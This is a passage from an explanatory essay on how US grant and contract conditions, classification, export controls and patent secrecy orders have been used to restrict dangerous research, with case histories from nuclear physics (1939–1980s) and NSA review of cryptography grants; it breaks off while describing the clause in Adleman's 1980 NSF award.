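# Grant conditions as a means of restricting the spread of dangerous research

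## Grant conditions and the other legal controls on research results

A grant condition is a term that the recipient of research money must keep or else lose the money or face a heavier penalty. Most conditions deal with accounting, laboratory animals or progress reports, but a few restrict the research or its results. A funder may require researchers to keep a finding secret, delay a paper while an official reads it, keep certain people off the project, or avoid a line of work. Governments have used such terms when they feared that open publication would help someone build a nuclear weapon, break a code or make a pathogen more dangerous. Most of the well-documented cases are American. The use of such terms has come up again with artificial intelligence, since some of the same agencies fund academic AI research.

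Governments also have controls that don't depend on funding. An official can classify information, a licensing office can refuse to let it be exported, and the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret. A grant condition differs from these in that the recipient has agreed to it.

### Grants, contracts and cooperative agreements

US federal research money reaches a university through one of three legal instruments, and since 1978 the choice among them has depended mainly on what the government wants from the arrangement. Under the U.S. Code chapter *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2022), an agency must use a procurement contract when its principal purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. It must use a grant when its principal purpose is to transfer something of value to support a public purpose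 authorised by law, and it doesn't expect "substantial involvement" in the work. A cooperative agreement has the same purpose as a grant, but the agency expects to be substantially involved. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, compares the government to a "patron" under a grant, a "partner" under a cooperative agreement and a "procurer" under a contract.

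Colorado State University explains to its researchers that federal contracts fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing code, while grants and cooperative agreements fall under the Uniform Guidance, a common set of rules for federal awards. According to Purdue University's *Grant vs Contract*, a lead scientist on a grant has more freedom to adapt the project and less responsibility to produce results, whereas a contractor answers to the sponsor for both the conduct of the work and the product.

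A funder can ask for more under a contract than under a grant, because a contract buys something for the funder's own use. An agency that pays for a study of how well one of its own ciphers would stand up to attack can reasonably specify what the study must cover and who may see it. If the agency gives grants only because it wants the country to have more good cryptographers, it receives no product and has much less of a claim on whatever they find.

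Rights in the results also differ between contracts and grants. COGR, an association of research universities, explained in 2009 that the government's unlimited licence to data from a contract lets it do nearly everything an owner could, including using, disclosing and modifying the data and distributing copies. Under a grant, recipients generally own the data and may copyright their publications without asking permission, according to NIH's *Rights in Data (Publication and Copyrighting)*, unless the award has other terms, as a cooperative agreement may.

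Contract research is still not secret by default. An unlimited licence lets an agency spread data but does not help it suppress them, and COGR notes that contractors can normally claim copyright in journal articles without government approval. An agency that wants to restrict publication has to write a separate clause, which is easier to put in a contract than in a grant. The agency also has some say over which instrument it uses, because the statute lets it choose a contract whenever it decides "in a specific instance" that a contract is appropriate, though it does not have the same freedom to choose a grant.

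### One award, five points of control

A university team that wants to study encryption might apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research across the sciences. The NSF can influence what happens to the team's results at five points.

At the proposal stage, an agency can refuse funding or ask another body whether to do so. In 1977 an NSF official agreed to send cryptography proposals for comment to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports the condition that the NSF would not accept a negative recommendation without reasons. Refusing is easy for the agency because the applicant has no award to lose and nobody has to prove misconduct. But the team can still do the same work with other funding.

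A university that accepts a grant agrees to its terms. NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026), in force since July 31, 2026, contain 61 numbered items, including "Reporting Classifiable Information" and an item on dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science work whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. The university must give the lead scientist a copy of the terms and monitor any partner institution it pays out of the grant. These conditions do not apply to individuals on NSF fellowships.

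Terms at this stage can also limit who takes part. The NASA Nebraska Space Grant's *Award Notification Attachment* (2026) warns researchers that Congress has barred NASA from using its appropriations to fund bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. This restriction holds more firmly because it comes from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks a program's authorising statute highest, followed by federal regulations, with agency guidance and the terms of individual grant agreements at the bottom. An agency cannot use a clause in an award letter to override a statute or regulation.

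**Conduct of the work.** Once the project is running, the team needs the NSF's written approval to change its objectives or scope, replace the lead scientist, or pass part of the work to another institution. These ordinary management rules are also useful for controlling risky research. If the encryption team comes across a more sensitive question than the one it proposed, it can't redirect the grant to that question without the NSF's approval.

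Ordinary grant terms on publication favor openness. For awards made since January 22, 2026, the NSF has required researchers to deposit their papers in its public repository at the time of publication, with no twelve-month delay, according to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update*. An agency that wants to hold results back has to add a special clause, as the NSF did in 1980 when it reserved up to sixty days to review possibly classifiable cryptography results.

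If the team ignores a term, the agency can first tighten the award by paying in arrears instead of in advance, or by requiring more reports and extra approvals. If that can't fix the problem, *Remedies for noncompliance*, a section of the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), lets the agency withhold payments, disallow costs, suspend or end the award, refuse further money for the project, or begin proceedings for debarment, a formal ban on receiving government money for a set period. The section lists no fines or prison terms, though it also lets the agency pursue any other remedy the law provides. None of these measures can recall a paper that is already published. If they work, it is because the university expects to apply for money again.

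Even when nobody has broken a rule, the Uniform Guidance allows an agency, as far as the law permits, to terminate an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The Congressional Research Service reports that the second Trump administration has ended billions of dollars in grants, often on the ground that they did not fit its policies. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, proposed letting agencies terminate an award whenever they find it in their own interest, and having senior appointees check applications against the president's priorities before any award. The proposal also included a ban on collaboration with certain foreign entities and tighter limits on the use of grant money for publication and conferences, according to Faegre Drinker's *OMB Proposes Extensive Reformation of Federal Grant Regulations*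 (2026). If it had taken effect, funders would have had more room to shape research at all five points.

A spending law signed on September 2 bars OMB from finalising its proposed grants rule through December 11, 2026, and the October 2024 version of the Uniform Guidance remains in force until then (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which opposes the rule, reports in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) that the NSF dropped the provisions of its draft guidance that rested solely on OMB's proposal, but that other agencies were still writing parts of the proposal into their policies in November despite the freeze.

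### Controls that need no money

Classification is the formal government decision that information is secret, with criminal penalties for disclosure. Only agencies with "original classification authority" can make it. The NSF lacked that authority in 1980, so it had to refer any worrying result to an agency that had it. An executive order of April 1982, since replaced, required grantees to protect any information they produced and believed required classification. Ordinary classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it binds mainly people who have the secret through government work or a security clearance.

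Nuclear information is the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons and special nuclear material. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes such data as essentially "born classified", meaning that it is secret from creation, even when an academic produces it without federal funding.

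In 1979 the government relied on that category to seek a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The court issued a preliminary injunction, even though the article drew on public sources, and lifted it after a newspaper printed similar information. The injunction was a prior restraint, a government order or rule that stops speech before it happens. American courts rarely accept prior restraints, which is one reason for an agency to prefer a grant condition that the recipient has signed.

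Export controls are licensing rules on sending listed goods or technical information abroad, or sharing the information with foreign nationals at home. The Commerce Department keeps one list, and the State Department keeps another for military items. The rule on sharing information at home troubles universities, because a talk at an open conference in the United States may count as an export if foreigners are in the room. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from a home address, warned an engineering society that papers on cryptography at its coming symposium could expose the society and the authors to prosecution on this ground. The society held the symposium, with faculty members presenting some of their students' papers as a legal precaution, and the government took no action. Much university work is now exempt from these rules under the fundamental research exclusion, which covers research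 whose results are ordinarily published freely.

A patent secrecy order forbids a patent applicant to disclose the invention. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he would face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. Wallerstein notes that the office did not justify the order, say when it would end or indicate whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. After protests and much press coverage, the government withdrew the order against Davida in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler in October. The National Research Council traces the Davida order to the NSA, though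 the Patent Office sent the letter. The office has no occasion to issue such an order to an inventor who never applies for a patent.

The remaining two controls have no legal force. Scientists can agree not to publish, as Leo Szilard urged fellow physicists to do with their work on uranium fission in early 1939. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed. American physicists organised a more successful one in 1940. Journal editors can also screen papers for danger. In 2003 a group of editors, most of them from life-science journals, announced that they would modify or decline papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit. An author rejected by one journal can still submit to another or post the paper online.

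| Control | Who decides | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant condition | The funding agency, within statute and regulation | The institution that takes the money, and partners it pays from the grant | Lost or withheld money, termination, debarment |
| Classification | Officials with classification authority | Mainly people with access through government work or a clearance | Prosecution, loss of clearance |
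| Restricted Data | Congress, by category | Everyone, funded or not | Injunction, prosecution |
| Export controls | Commerce and State Departments | Anyone who exports listed goods or data, or shares the data with foreign nationals | Fines, prosecution |
| Patent secrecy order | The Patent Office, at a security agency's request | The patent applicant | Fine or prison |
| Voluntary silence | The scientists themselves | Those who agree to it | Colleagues' disapproval |
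| Journal screening | Editors and reviewers | Authors who submit to that journal | Rejection |

### What consent buys, and where it runs out

Grant conditions appeal to the government because the recipient consents to them, so it needs no general law against publishing the information. Congress would have to debate a statute on dangerous cryptography papers, and someone would challenge it in court, whereas the NSF could put its 1980 review clause into a single award letter. A condition can also be written to fit one project, while a licensing list has to describe whole classes of technology. If a condition works badly, the agency can drop it from the next award.

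How freely a recipient consents to a grant condition depends on its alternatives. A university that funds its laboratories largely with federal grants may be unable in practice to refuse a condition it dislikes, and courts have had to decide how far the government may use that dependence to restrict speech.

The weakness of grant conditions is that they bind only people who take the money. They could not have bound *The Progressive*, which needed no research grant to print an article, or Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory was in another country. A researcher at home can also turn down an award and do the same work for a company or a private foundation. How well a funder's conditions can control dangerous results therefore depends largely on how far the funder dominates the field. An agency that pays for nearly all the work on a subject, and owns the only equipment that can do it, has far more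 control than one that pays for a tenth of it.

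## Secrecy as a term of the research contract in nuclear physics

In the 1940s and 1950s, the American government came close to funding nearly all of the country's nuclear physics research and owning the equipment. It made secrecy a condition of the funding, and for a time it got most of what it wanted. A little earlier, physicists had tried to keep the same kind of results secret without being paid to do so.

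### Physicists censor themselves, 1939–1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who moved to New York before the war, had been thinking since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split further nuclei. A fast enough reaction is a bomb. In 1935 Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The British were unenthusiastic. When news that uranium nuclei could split reached New York in January 1939, Szilard tried again with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976).

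By the end of March Szilard and a few fellow refugees had a workable scheme. Physicists would send their papers to journals, so that the date of receipt protected their claim to the discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong but said he would go along with the majority.

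Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris turned down Szilard's proposal to withhold publication. The French doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia. They expected trouble raising money for nuclear power if others published first. They also believed, because of a misleading American press release, that the news was already out. On April 22 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and their paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Szilard had no way to reward the French for silence or punish them for refusing it.

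A year later Szilard wrote to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's new uranium committee, that young physicists who gave up publishing were making a sacrifice and should be compensated, perhaps with a supplement to their university salaries from a special fund. The committee did nothing about the proposal. At one of its rare meetings, in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

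Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, argued for censorship soon after joining a division of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The council set up a committee on publications and put Breit in charge of its subcommittee on uranium. In mid-June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists that described the first step towards plutonium, an element that can fuel a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

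By then Breit had begun asking journal editors to send any paper on fission to the subcommittee before printing it. Its members circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones, and sent the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the subcommittee completely controlled what American journals printed on fission, and no government official took part.

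Withholding papers depended on conditions that Szilard could not have arranged in 1939. In 1940 German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran Berkeley's radiation laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Nearly all important American physics papers also passed through one editor's office, so a few letters were enough to stop them.

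The case that secrecy mattered rests largely on one number, which Columbia decided to withhold shortly before Breit's subcommittee existed. Fermi and Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, had found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, so physicists could use it to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually persuaded him to keep the figure secret. German scientists measured carbon later that year, got the wrong result, and chose a far rarer material that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can know whether the Germans would have trusted an American figure over their own, but it would at least have given them a reason to measure again.

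### Secrecy as a term of payment

From 1941 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that ran American war research, paid universities by contract to do nuclear work. The Army's Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, later took over. A university that signed had to keep the results secret and admit only people whom the government had cleared. Breit's subcommittee had asked authors to delay publication, but the contracts made the work secret from the day it began, including the fact that it existed. Fermi, who had found secrecy repellent in 1939, spent the war working under these terms, as did most of the country's nuclear physicists. By then the government was paying for practically all fission research in the United States, so physicists who wanted to do any had little choice but to accept.

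The government also divided the knowledge among its contractors. Barely twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of the Manhattan Project, according to Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, in a study printed with the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

Secrecy probably made it harder to catch a mistake in the Manhattan Project's work on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the rest, because outsiders who might have spotted the fault were not allowed to know that the project existed. Wellerstein (2012) points out in *Zippe's Centrifuges* that the project tried many ways of making bomb fuel but usually gave each one to a single laboratory under a single leader. The centrifuge went to Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia,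 who could not get it to run reliably, and the project dropped it in 1944. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who has written a history of the machine, thinks engineers could have made it work with methods that were already decades old.

The contracts also did not bind people who had never signed one. Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012) describes how nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to learn how the bomb worked and publish what they found. They started with the government's public account and extrapolated where they felt able to. Their department chairman wrote in the introduction to their book that free research in nuclear physics had "ceased abruptly in 1941". The War Department objected to the book, but the physicists had drawn on public material. Patent secrecy orders gave officials more control over inventors outside the project,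 but they also reduced later invention, an effect economists have since measured.

### Secret and open contracts under the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress had to decide in 1946 whether wartime secrecy should continue. The first version of the Atomic Energy Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have allowed "basic scientific information" to circulate freely and let a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) restrict only "related technical information". Fermi and other prominent physicists wanted at least this much freedom. But early in 1946 the senators learned of Soviet espionage against nuclear projects in the United States and Canada. The secretary of war also warned them that the Espionage Act did not clearly cover military information that private persons discovered for themselves.

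By April 1946 the senators drafting the Atomic Energy Act had given up trying to separate science from technique. They instead created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the use of nuclear fuel for power as well as weapons. Only the Atomic Energy Commission could decide that any of this information was safe to publish, so in this one field Congress reversed the usual presumption in favour of publication.

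The AEC took over from the Army in January 1947 and had to decide what research university scientists could do in the open. It first opened a few topics, such as radiation instruments and particle accelerators. In August 1948 it lifted restrictions on mathematics, instrumentation and all physical and biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or elements above atomic number 90, which include uranium and plutonium. A biologist with AEC money for radiation research could therefore publish like anyone else, but a chemist studying uranium could not. Much of the secret work took place in separate laboratories that universities managed for the government, as the University of California did at Los Alamos.

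Sorting university research by subject, rather than reviewing papers one at a time, let scientists know before taking the money whether they could publish their results. It also meant the AEC did not have to read every manuscript it funded. But somebody had to guess in advance which subjects would turn out to be dangerous.

After 1954 private companies could also see Restricted Data if they agreed to the AEC's security rules. Hewlett observes that for years the AEC did not need to test its claim over privately produced information, because nearly everyone who produced Restricted Data worked for it under contract or had signed an access agreement.

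Government lawyers weren't sure that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) claim to control private research would survive a legal test. In 1947 the attorney general thought that Congress had meant the law to cover such research, but admitted that applying it there was "not lacking in difficulties". In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, doubted that the AEC had this power at all. The Atomic Energy Act required a prospective contractor or licensee to promise in writing that nobody would see Restricted Data before passing a security investigation. Barrett reasoned that Congress would hardly have bothered with the promise if the AEC could control everybody anyway. On this reading, the AEC's power over researchers came from their consent. The AEC's staff replied that the law's phrase "all data" should be taken literally.

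### The centrifuge project at the University of Virginia

In the late 1950s the AEC paid for university research that it probably should have classified from the start. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, had helped solve the centrifuge's mechanical problems while a prisoner in the Soviet Union. American intelligence learned of this after the Soviets released him in 1956. The AEC brought him to Washington for a briefing in 1957 and recruited him the next year to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, Beams's university, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

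The Virginia project was unclassified. At the time, AEC policy allowed open work on the mechanical design of centrifuges until it became apparent that a design could reasonably produce large quantities of uranium-235, the key isotope in bomb-grade uranium. This rule is flawed because secrecy begins only when the research succeeds, and by then the open progress reports have described most of the steps that led there.

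By Zippe's later account, the university had also made an agreement with Degussa, the German company that had been employing him, to exchange information about the work without limit. The programme's managers understood that the subject was sensitive and classified at least one paper that Zippe had written outside his contract, but the work he did under the contract stayed open. Zippe's group set out its main results in a final report in July 1960.

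By then the AEC was alarmed. In February 1960 its contractor Union Carbide had concluded that even a country with limited industry could use centrifuges to make fuel for a few weapons, in a plant small enough to hide. AEC staff recommended secrecy in April. They knew that American secrecy would achieve little while West German and Dutch scientists were publishing freely, so American officials went to Europe in July to ask for matching rules.

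In *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, Burr (2015) uses declassified records to follow the talks. The Germans worried that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme, and they were furious when the negotiations leaked to a trade newsletter. They announced secrecy rules anyway in October 1960, and the Dutch followed early in 1961. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, doubted that anyone could keep the technology under control but thought it "worth trying".

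The AEC also lost its expert, Zippe, because of the new secrecy. As a foreigner, he could not work on a classified project, so he went back to Germany in July 1960. Time's *Atoms at Retail* soon reported that he was at Degussa, which was building centrifuges experimentally. Wellerstein writes that Americans now needed a security clearance to work on centrifuges, while Europeans were less restricted. That was true for some months, but Burr's records show that the German and Dutch governments had their own secrecy rules within about a year.

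But they could not recall the Virginia report. The British had restarted their own centrifuge programme after hearing about Zippe's work, and the head of Iraq's programme later wrote that he had obtained a copy of the report.

The effect of the open contract is harder to judge. Degussa had filed German patents on centrifuge designs in October 1958, so some of the knowledge would have become public whatever happened in Virginia. Wellerstein adds that the machine contained no real secret, only a few clever solutions to engineering problems. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) reviews the centrifuge histories of twenty countries and concludes that nearly all states can now build the basic machine without foreign help. If Kemp is right, secrecy in Virginia could have delayed the spread of centrifuges but not stopped it.

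Delay is still useful when the subject is nuclear weapons. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier had been real but slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Only a handful of countries ran centrifuges on an industrial scale before the mid-1970s. At that point A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs from a Dutch enrichment plant and used them to start Pakistan's programme, which later supplied Iran and North Korea. Khan took the designs from inside the classified system, so a secret contract in Virginia would not have stopped him. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the fifteen-year delay came from secrecy rather than from difficult engineering or a lack of interest.

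### Laser fusion

The centrifuge work was open for too long, whereas laser fusion was probably kept secret longer than it should have been. In laser fusion, researchers fire lasers at a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel to squeeze and heat it until its nuclei fuse and release energy. The method interested people who hoped to build power stations. It also interested weapons designers, because hydrogen bombs depend on compressing fuel too.

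Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, had AEC contracts and also consulted for KMS Industries, a Michigan company that wanted to develop laser fusion commercially. On July 13, 1970, Brueckner filed a patent application for fusion fuel pellets. Two weeks later the AEC issued its *Classification Bulletin WNP-35* (1970), which made secret both experiments on compressing material with lasers and "theoretical calculations" about it, so even work a physicist did only on paper could now be a government secret.

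The Patent Office put Brueckner's application under a secrecy order that October for four years. It then refused the patent because it considered the pellet an atomic weapon. A court overruled the refusal in June 1980, after Brueckner had waited a decade for a decision. By then even the Department of Energy, the AEC's successor, had taken his side.

According to a note in the House committee's report, the AEC did not classify the central ideas of laser fusion until 1972, but the bulletin shows that they were already secret in 1970. The committee probably confused classification with declassification, since American weapons scientists published the compression idea in 1972. Much of the detail stayed secret for another two decades.

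The effect of this secrecy on researchers depended on who funded them. Brueckner recalled in an oral-history interview with the American Institute of Physics (AIP) that he could not take a classified contract to the University of California, so the secret work went to a company. KMS spent its own money but still needed the AEC's approval to continue. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, had reported that the government had only once classified information that private researchers produced independently. It published a correction after a former head of the Department of Energy's classification office recalled that some of KMS's technology had also been classified this way. Laser fusion is therefore a rare case in which the government used the power that Barrett doubted it had.

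Physicists abroad were under no such rules. Soviet scientists had reported fusion neutrons from a laser-heated target in 1968, before the AEC's bulletin, and in the 1980s Japanese and West German groups published work on targets similar to those American laboratories kept secret. American university physicists could read these papers but could not learn from their own government's scientists whether the ideas in them were right. In December 1993 the Department of Energy decided to declassify parts of the field. *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (Physics Today, 1994) reported that foreign researchers then got their first detailed look at experiments on the world's most powerful fusion laser, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

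The secrecy had a reason, since some of the withheld information was relevant to nuclear weapons. It would also be wrong to blame secrecy for the lack of a laser-fusion power station. Scienceline, reporting a talk by Wellerstein, lists rivalries and technological limits alongside government secrecy among the reasons KMS failed. Livermore did not get more energy out of a pellet than the laser had put in until December 2022, and it used a much bigger laser. Secrecy mostly hindered ordinary scientific exchange, and the AEC gained little from it once foreign groups were publishing.

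### How much the government's monopoly explains

Contract secrecy may have worked in nuclear physics because the government was the only large buyer and owned the materials. The funding figures partly support this explanation. According to the House committee's report, the federal government spent $162 million on basic research in 1952, of which $72 million came from the Defense Department and $34 million from the AEC. Security agencies therefore paid for about two-thirds of federal basic research in all fields. By 1980, the share paid by the Defense Department and the Department of Energy had fallen to about a fifth.

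The government's ownership of nuclear materials probably gave it more control over research than its funding did. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act made fissionable material a government monopoly, so a university physicist who wanted to study plutonium had to get it from the Atomic Energy Commission, on the Commission's terms. A rich private foundation could not have offered an alternative for plutonium research, but it could have for research on centrifuges and lasers, because engineers can design and test these machines without government plutonium. In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop centrifuges with their own money.

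The AEC responded by extending its conditions to companies it was not paying. From April 1961 a company that wanted to work on centrifuges under an AEC permit had to accept the security rules even if it wanted no AEC data. Three years later AEC staff proposed that the agency stop giving companies its centrifuge data, because its own contractors were far ahead of private industry. Staff also noticed a problem that was harder to deal with, which was that many engineers developing commercial devices had worked on classified AEC projects and could carry the ideas to a new employer.

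It is difficult to give the monopoly full credit for the secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act backed every AEC contract with criminal penalties, so a physicist who kept quiet may have feared prison as much as the loss of a laboratory. The controls also succeeded mostly in keeping results out of journals. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist inside the Manhattan Project, passed bomb information to the Soviet Union while working under all of the project's rules, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

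The number of people with access to the information also matters. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had ever held a clearance for centrifuge information, according to an AEC report that Burr published, compared with more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons information. The government had kept the American centrifuge group very small, but this did not restrict the engineers in Europe.

The Department of Energy, which ran the system, told Congress in June 1980 that treating nuclear information as secret from birth was as vital in an age of proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the war. It counted the *Progressive* case as a success for the law, although the magazine had eventually published its hydrogen bomb article. Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman, asked one of the department's lawyers whether the real weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. The lawyer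 answered that this "may very well be true".

Alex Wellerstein is more sceptical in *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy. He presents the system as something officials and scientists put together under wartime pressure and have argued about ever since, rather than a natural consequence of the physics. The bargaining over the 1946 Act fits this account, and so does laser fusion, where the AEC moved the line between secret and open within a few years although the physics had not changed.

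The centrifuge supports the defenders' case better than it first appears to. The AEC was paying for the work in Virginia and was entitled to make it secret in 1958. It lost control of the results because it misjudged the subject, and a stricter contract would have kept at least the American report out of circulation. This supports choosing contract terms carefully. The department's claim to control the ideas of people it does not pay has much weaker support, since the two best-known attempts to do so ended with the hydrogen bomb article in print and Brueckner's application declassified.

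## Review before publication in cryptography grants

The government never had this kind of control over cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. Until the 1970s most advanced work took place inside the NSA, which could stop its employees from publishing. Then university mathematicians and computer scientists began working on the subject with grants from the NSF, which expected them to publish. The NSA did not fund these researchers, and they did not need its equipment. Between 1975 and 1982 it looked for ways to see their work before publication, and it tried hardest to do this through the NSF's grants.

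### The NSA asks to see proposals

In June 1975 an NSF grantee who also worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an NSF programme director, that only the NSA could legally fund research in cryptography. Weingarten held up new grants in the field and asked the NSF's lawyers whether this was true. Six days later they replied that they could find no such law, and that the NSA's own lawyers knew of none. The House Committee on Government Operations later set out the memos and letters that followed.

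On April 20, 1977, two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Weingarten. They suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. When Weingarten said that the lawyers had already checked this, they dropped the point, remarking only that they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten agreed at the meeting to send proposals for comment, but ruled out any review of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why." In notes on the meeting, Weingarten guessed that the NSA was worried because banking and mail were moving onto computers and would soon need strong codes too.

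The two agencies then described the agreement differently. Corry thanked the NSF in May for its willingness to consider "the security implications of grant applications". John Pasta, who headed the NSF division, told colleagues that the NSF had not agreed to this and that the division wanted only the NSA's technical opinion. In November Pasta wrote to Corry that the NSF would treat any NSA comment as an ordinary review. An applicant could therefore ask for an unsigned copy, which would make it hard for the NSA to object on secret grounds.

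By then the NSA had already missed the proposal it would most have wanted to stop. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can unlock it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon turned the idea into a practical system, RSA. An NSF grant partly funded Rivest's work on it, and the NSA had reviewed the application. In an article on Hellman's dispute with the agency, Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes an internal NSA history, according to which the wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

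The Office of Naval Research had also helped pay for RSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in the summer of 1977, visited its head and got a promise that the office would coordinate such grants with the NSA in future. The NSF had made no comparable promise.

### The warning letter and the Davida order

Joseph Meyer was the NSA employee who warned the IEEE, an engineering society, about its 1977 symposium, and he had mostly Hellman's papers in mind. Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether it was safe to go ahead. Schwartz thought publication was legal. Hellman remembers him adding that Stanford would defend its researchers but could not pay their fines or go to jail for them. Hellman presented papers by two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, who agreed to let him do so only after speaking to their families. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that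 Meyer had acted alone.

An April 1978 order forbidding George Davida to describe an encryption device affected NSF research more directly. An NSF grant had supported the work, and Davida had described some of it in a proposal to the NSF. His department may also have sent a technical report to anyone who asked. The order still required Davida to name the people who had received the report, which would have drawn colleagues into the case. He learned of the order by telephone, and several students waiting nearby overheard the call.

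A Patent Office official told Congress in 1980 that the office would issue a secrecy order whenever the NSA asked, though it might question a request that looked obviously wrong. The official said this applied even to inventions from NSF grants whose terms required publication.

Inman called the Davida order a mistake by middle managers, since the material was already public, and denied that it threatened academic freedom. He argued that a researcher who published in a journal would have received no order, whereas a patent applicant wanted to make a profit. Davida replied that the university would have received most of the profit and could have spent it on research. Inman then required a board of senior NSA staff to approve requests for secrecy orders. By 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than forty years old.

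An internal NSA panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade researchers and companies to cooperate. Inman told the journal *Science* in 1978 that the NSA would like powers similar to the government's powers over atomic energy information. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA's history describes the resulting bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer controls of this kind. That left persuasion, which the NSA could begin through research funding.

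### The Adleman and Rivest proposals

In September 1978 the NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested that the NSA start its own programme of unclassified university grants, worth perhaps $2–3 million. He added that the NSF could often spend less on a field once another agency was supporting it. Inman answered that having the NSA take responsibility for much of the work was "most attractive". The programme started more than three years later.

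In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. Wallerstein reports that the NSA expected open publication of the results to seriously harm national security. The NSA suggested that both researchers contact it about funding. On August 14 an NSF official telephoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal, and explained only that this was an "interagency matter". According to *Science*, the NSF had apparently never before refused funding for reasons unrelated to merit.

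Inman telephoned Adleman the next day to say the NSA wanted to fund his work, which concerned what makes a computation hard or easy, a basic question in computer science. Adleman refused, fearing that the NSA might classify the research and then cut off the money if a researcher objected, with no fair procedure for challenging the decision. Rivest, who had submitted a renewal application a year early and had not yet heard from the NSA, was also alarmed.

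Inman gave *Science* a milder account, saying that the NSA was ready to start funding research and these two proposals looked like good ones to begin with. Both explanations may be true. But an agency that only wanted to support good mathematics would not have needed to take over proposals the NSF was already considering, and Inman's letters had described the likely results as harmful.

The National Research Council reports that the White House eventually decided that the NSA and the NSF would both keep funding cryptography. A mathematician who disliked the NSA's terms could therefore still choose the NSF instead, as Adleman had just done. Nuclear physicists had lacked this choice.

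### The clause in Adleman's award

The NSF approved Adleman's proposal on December 9, 1980, and attached a paragraph about classification to the award letter. In it, the NSF first assured the grantee that it expected basic research to be classified only "in very rare instances", then imposed several duties.

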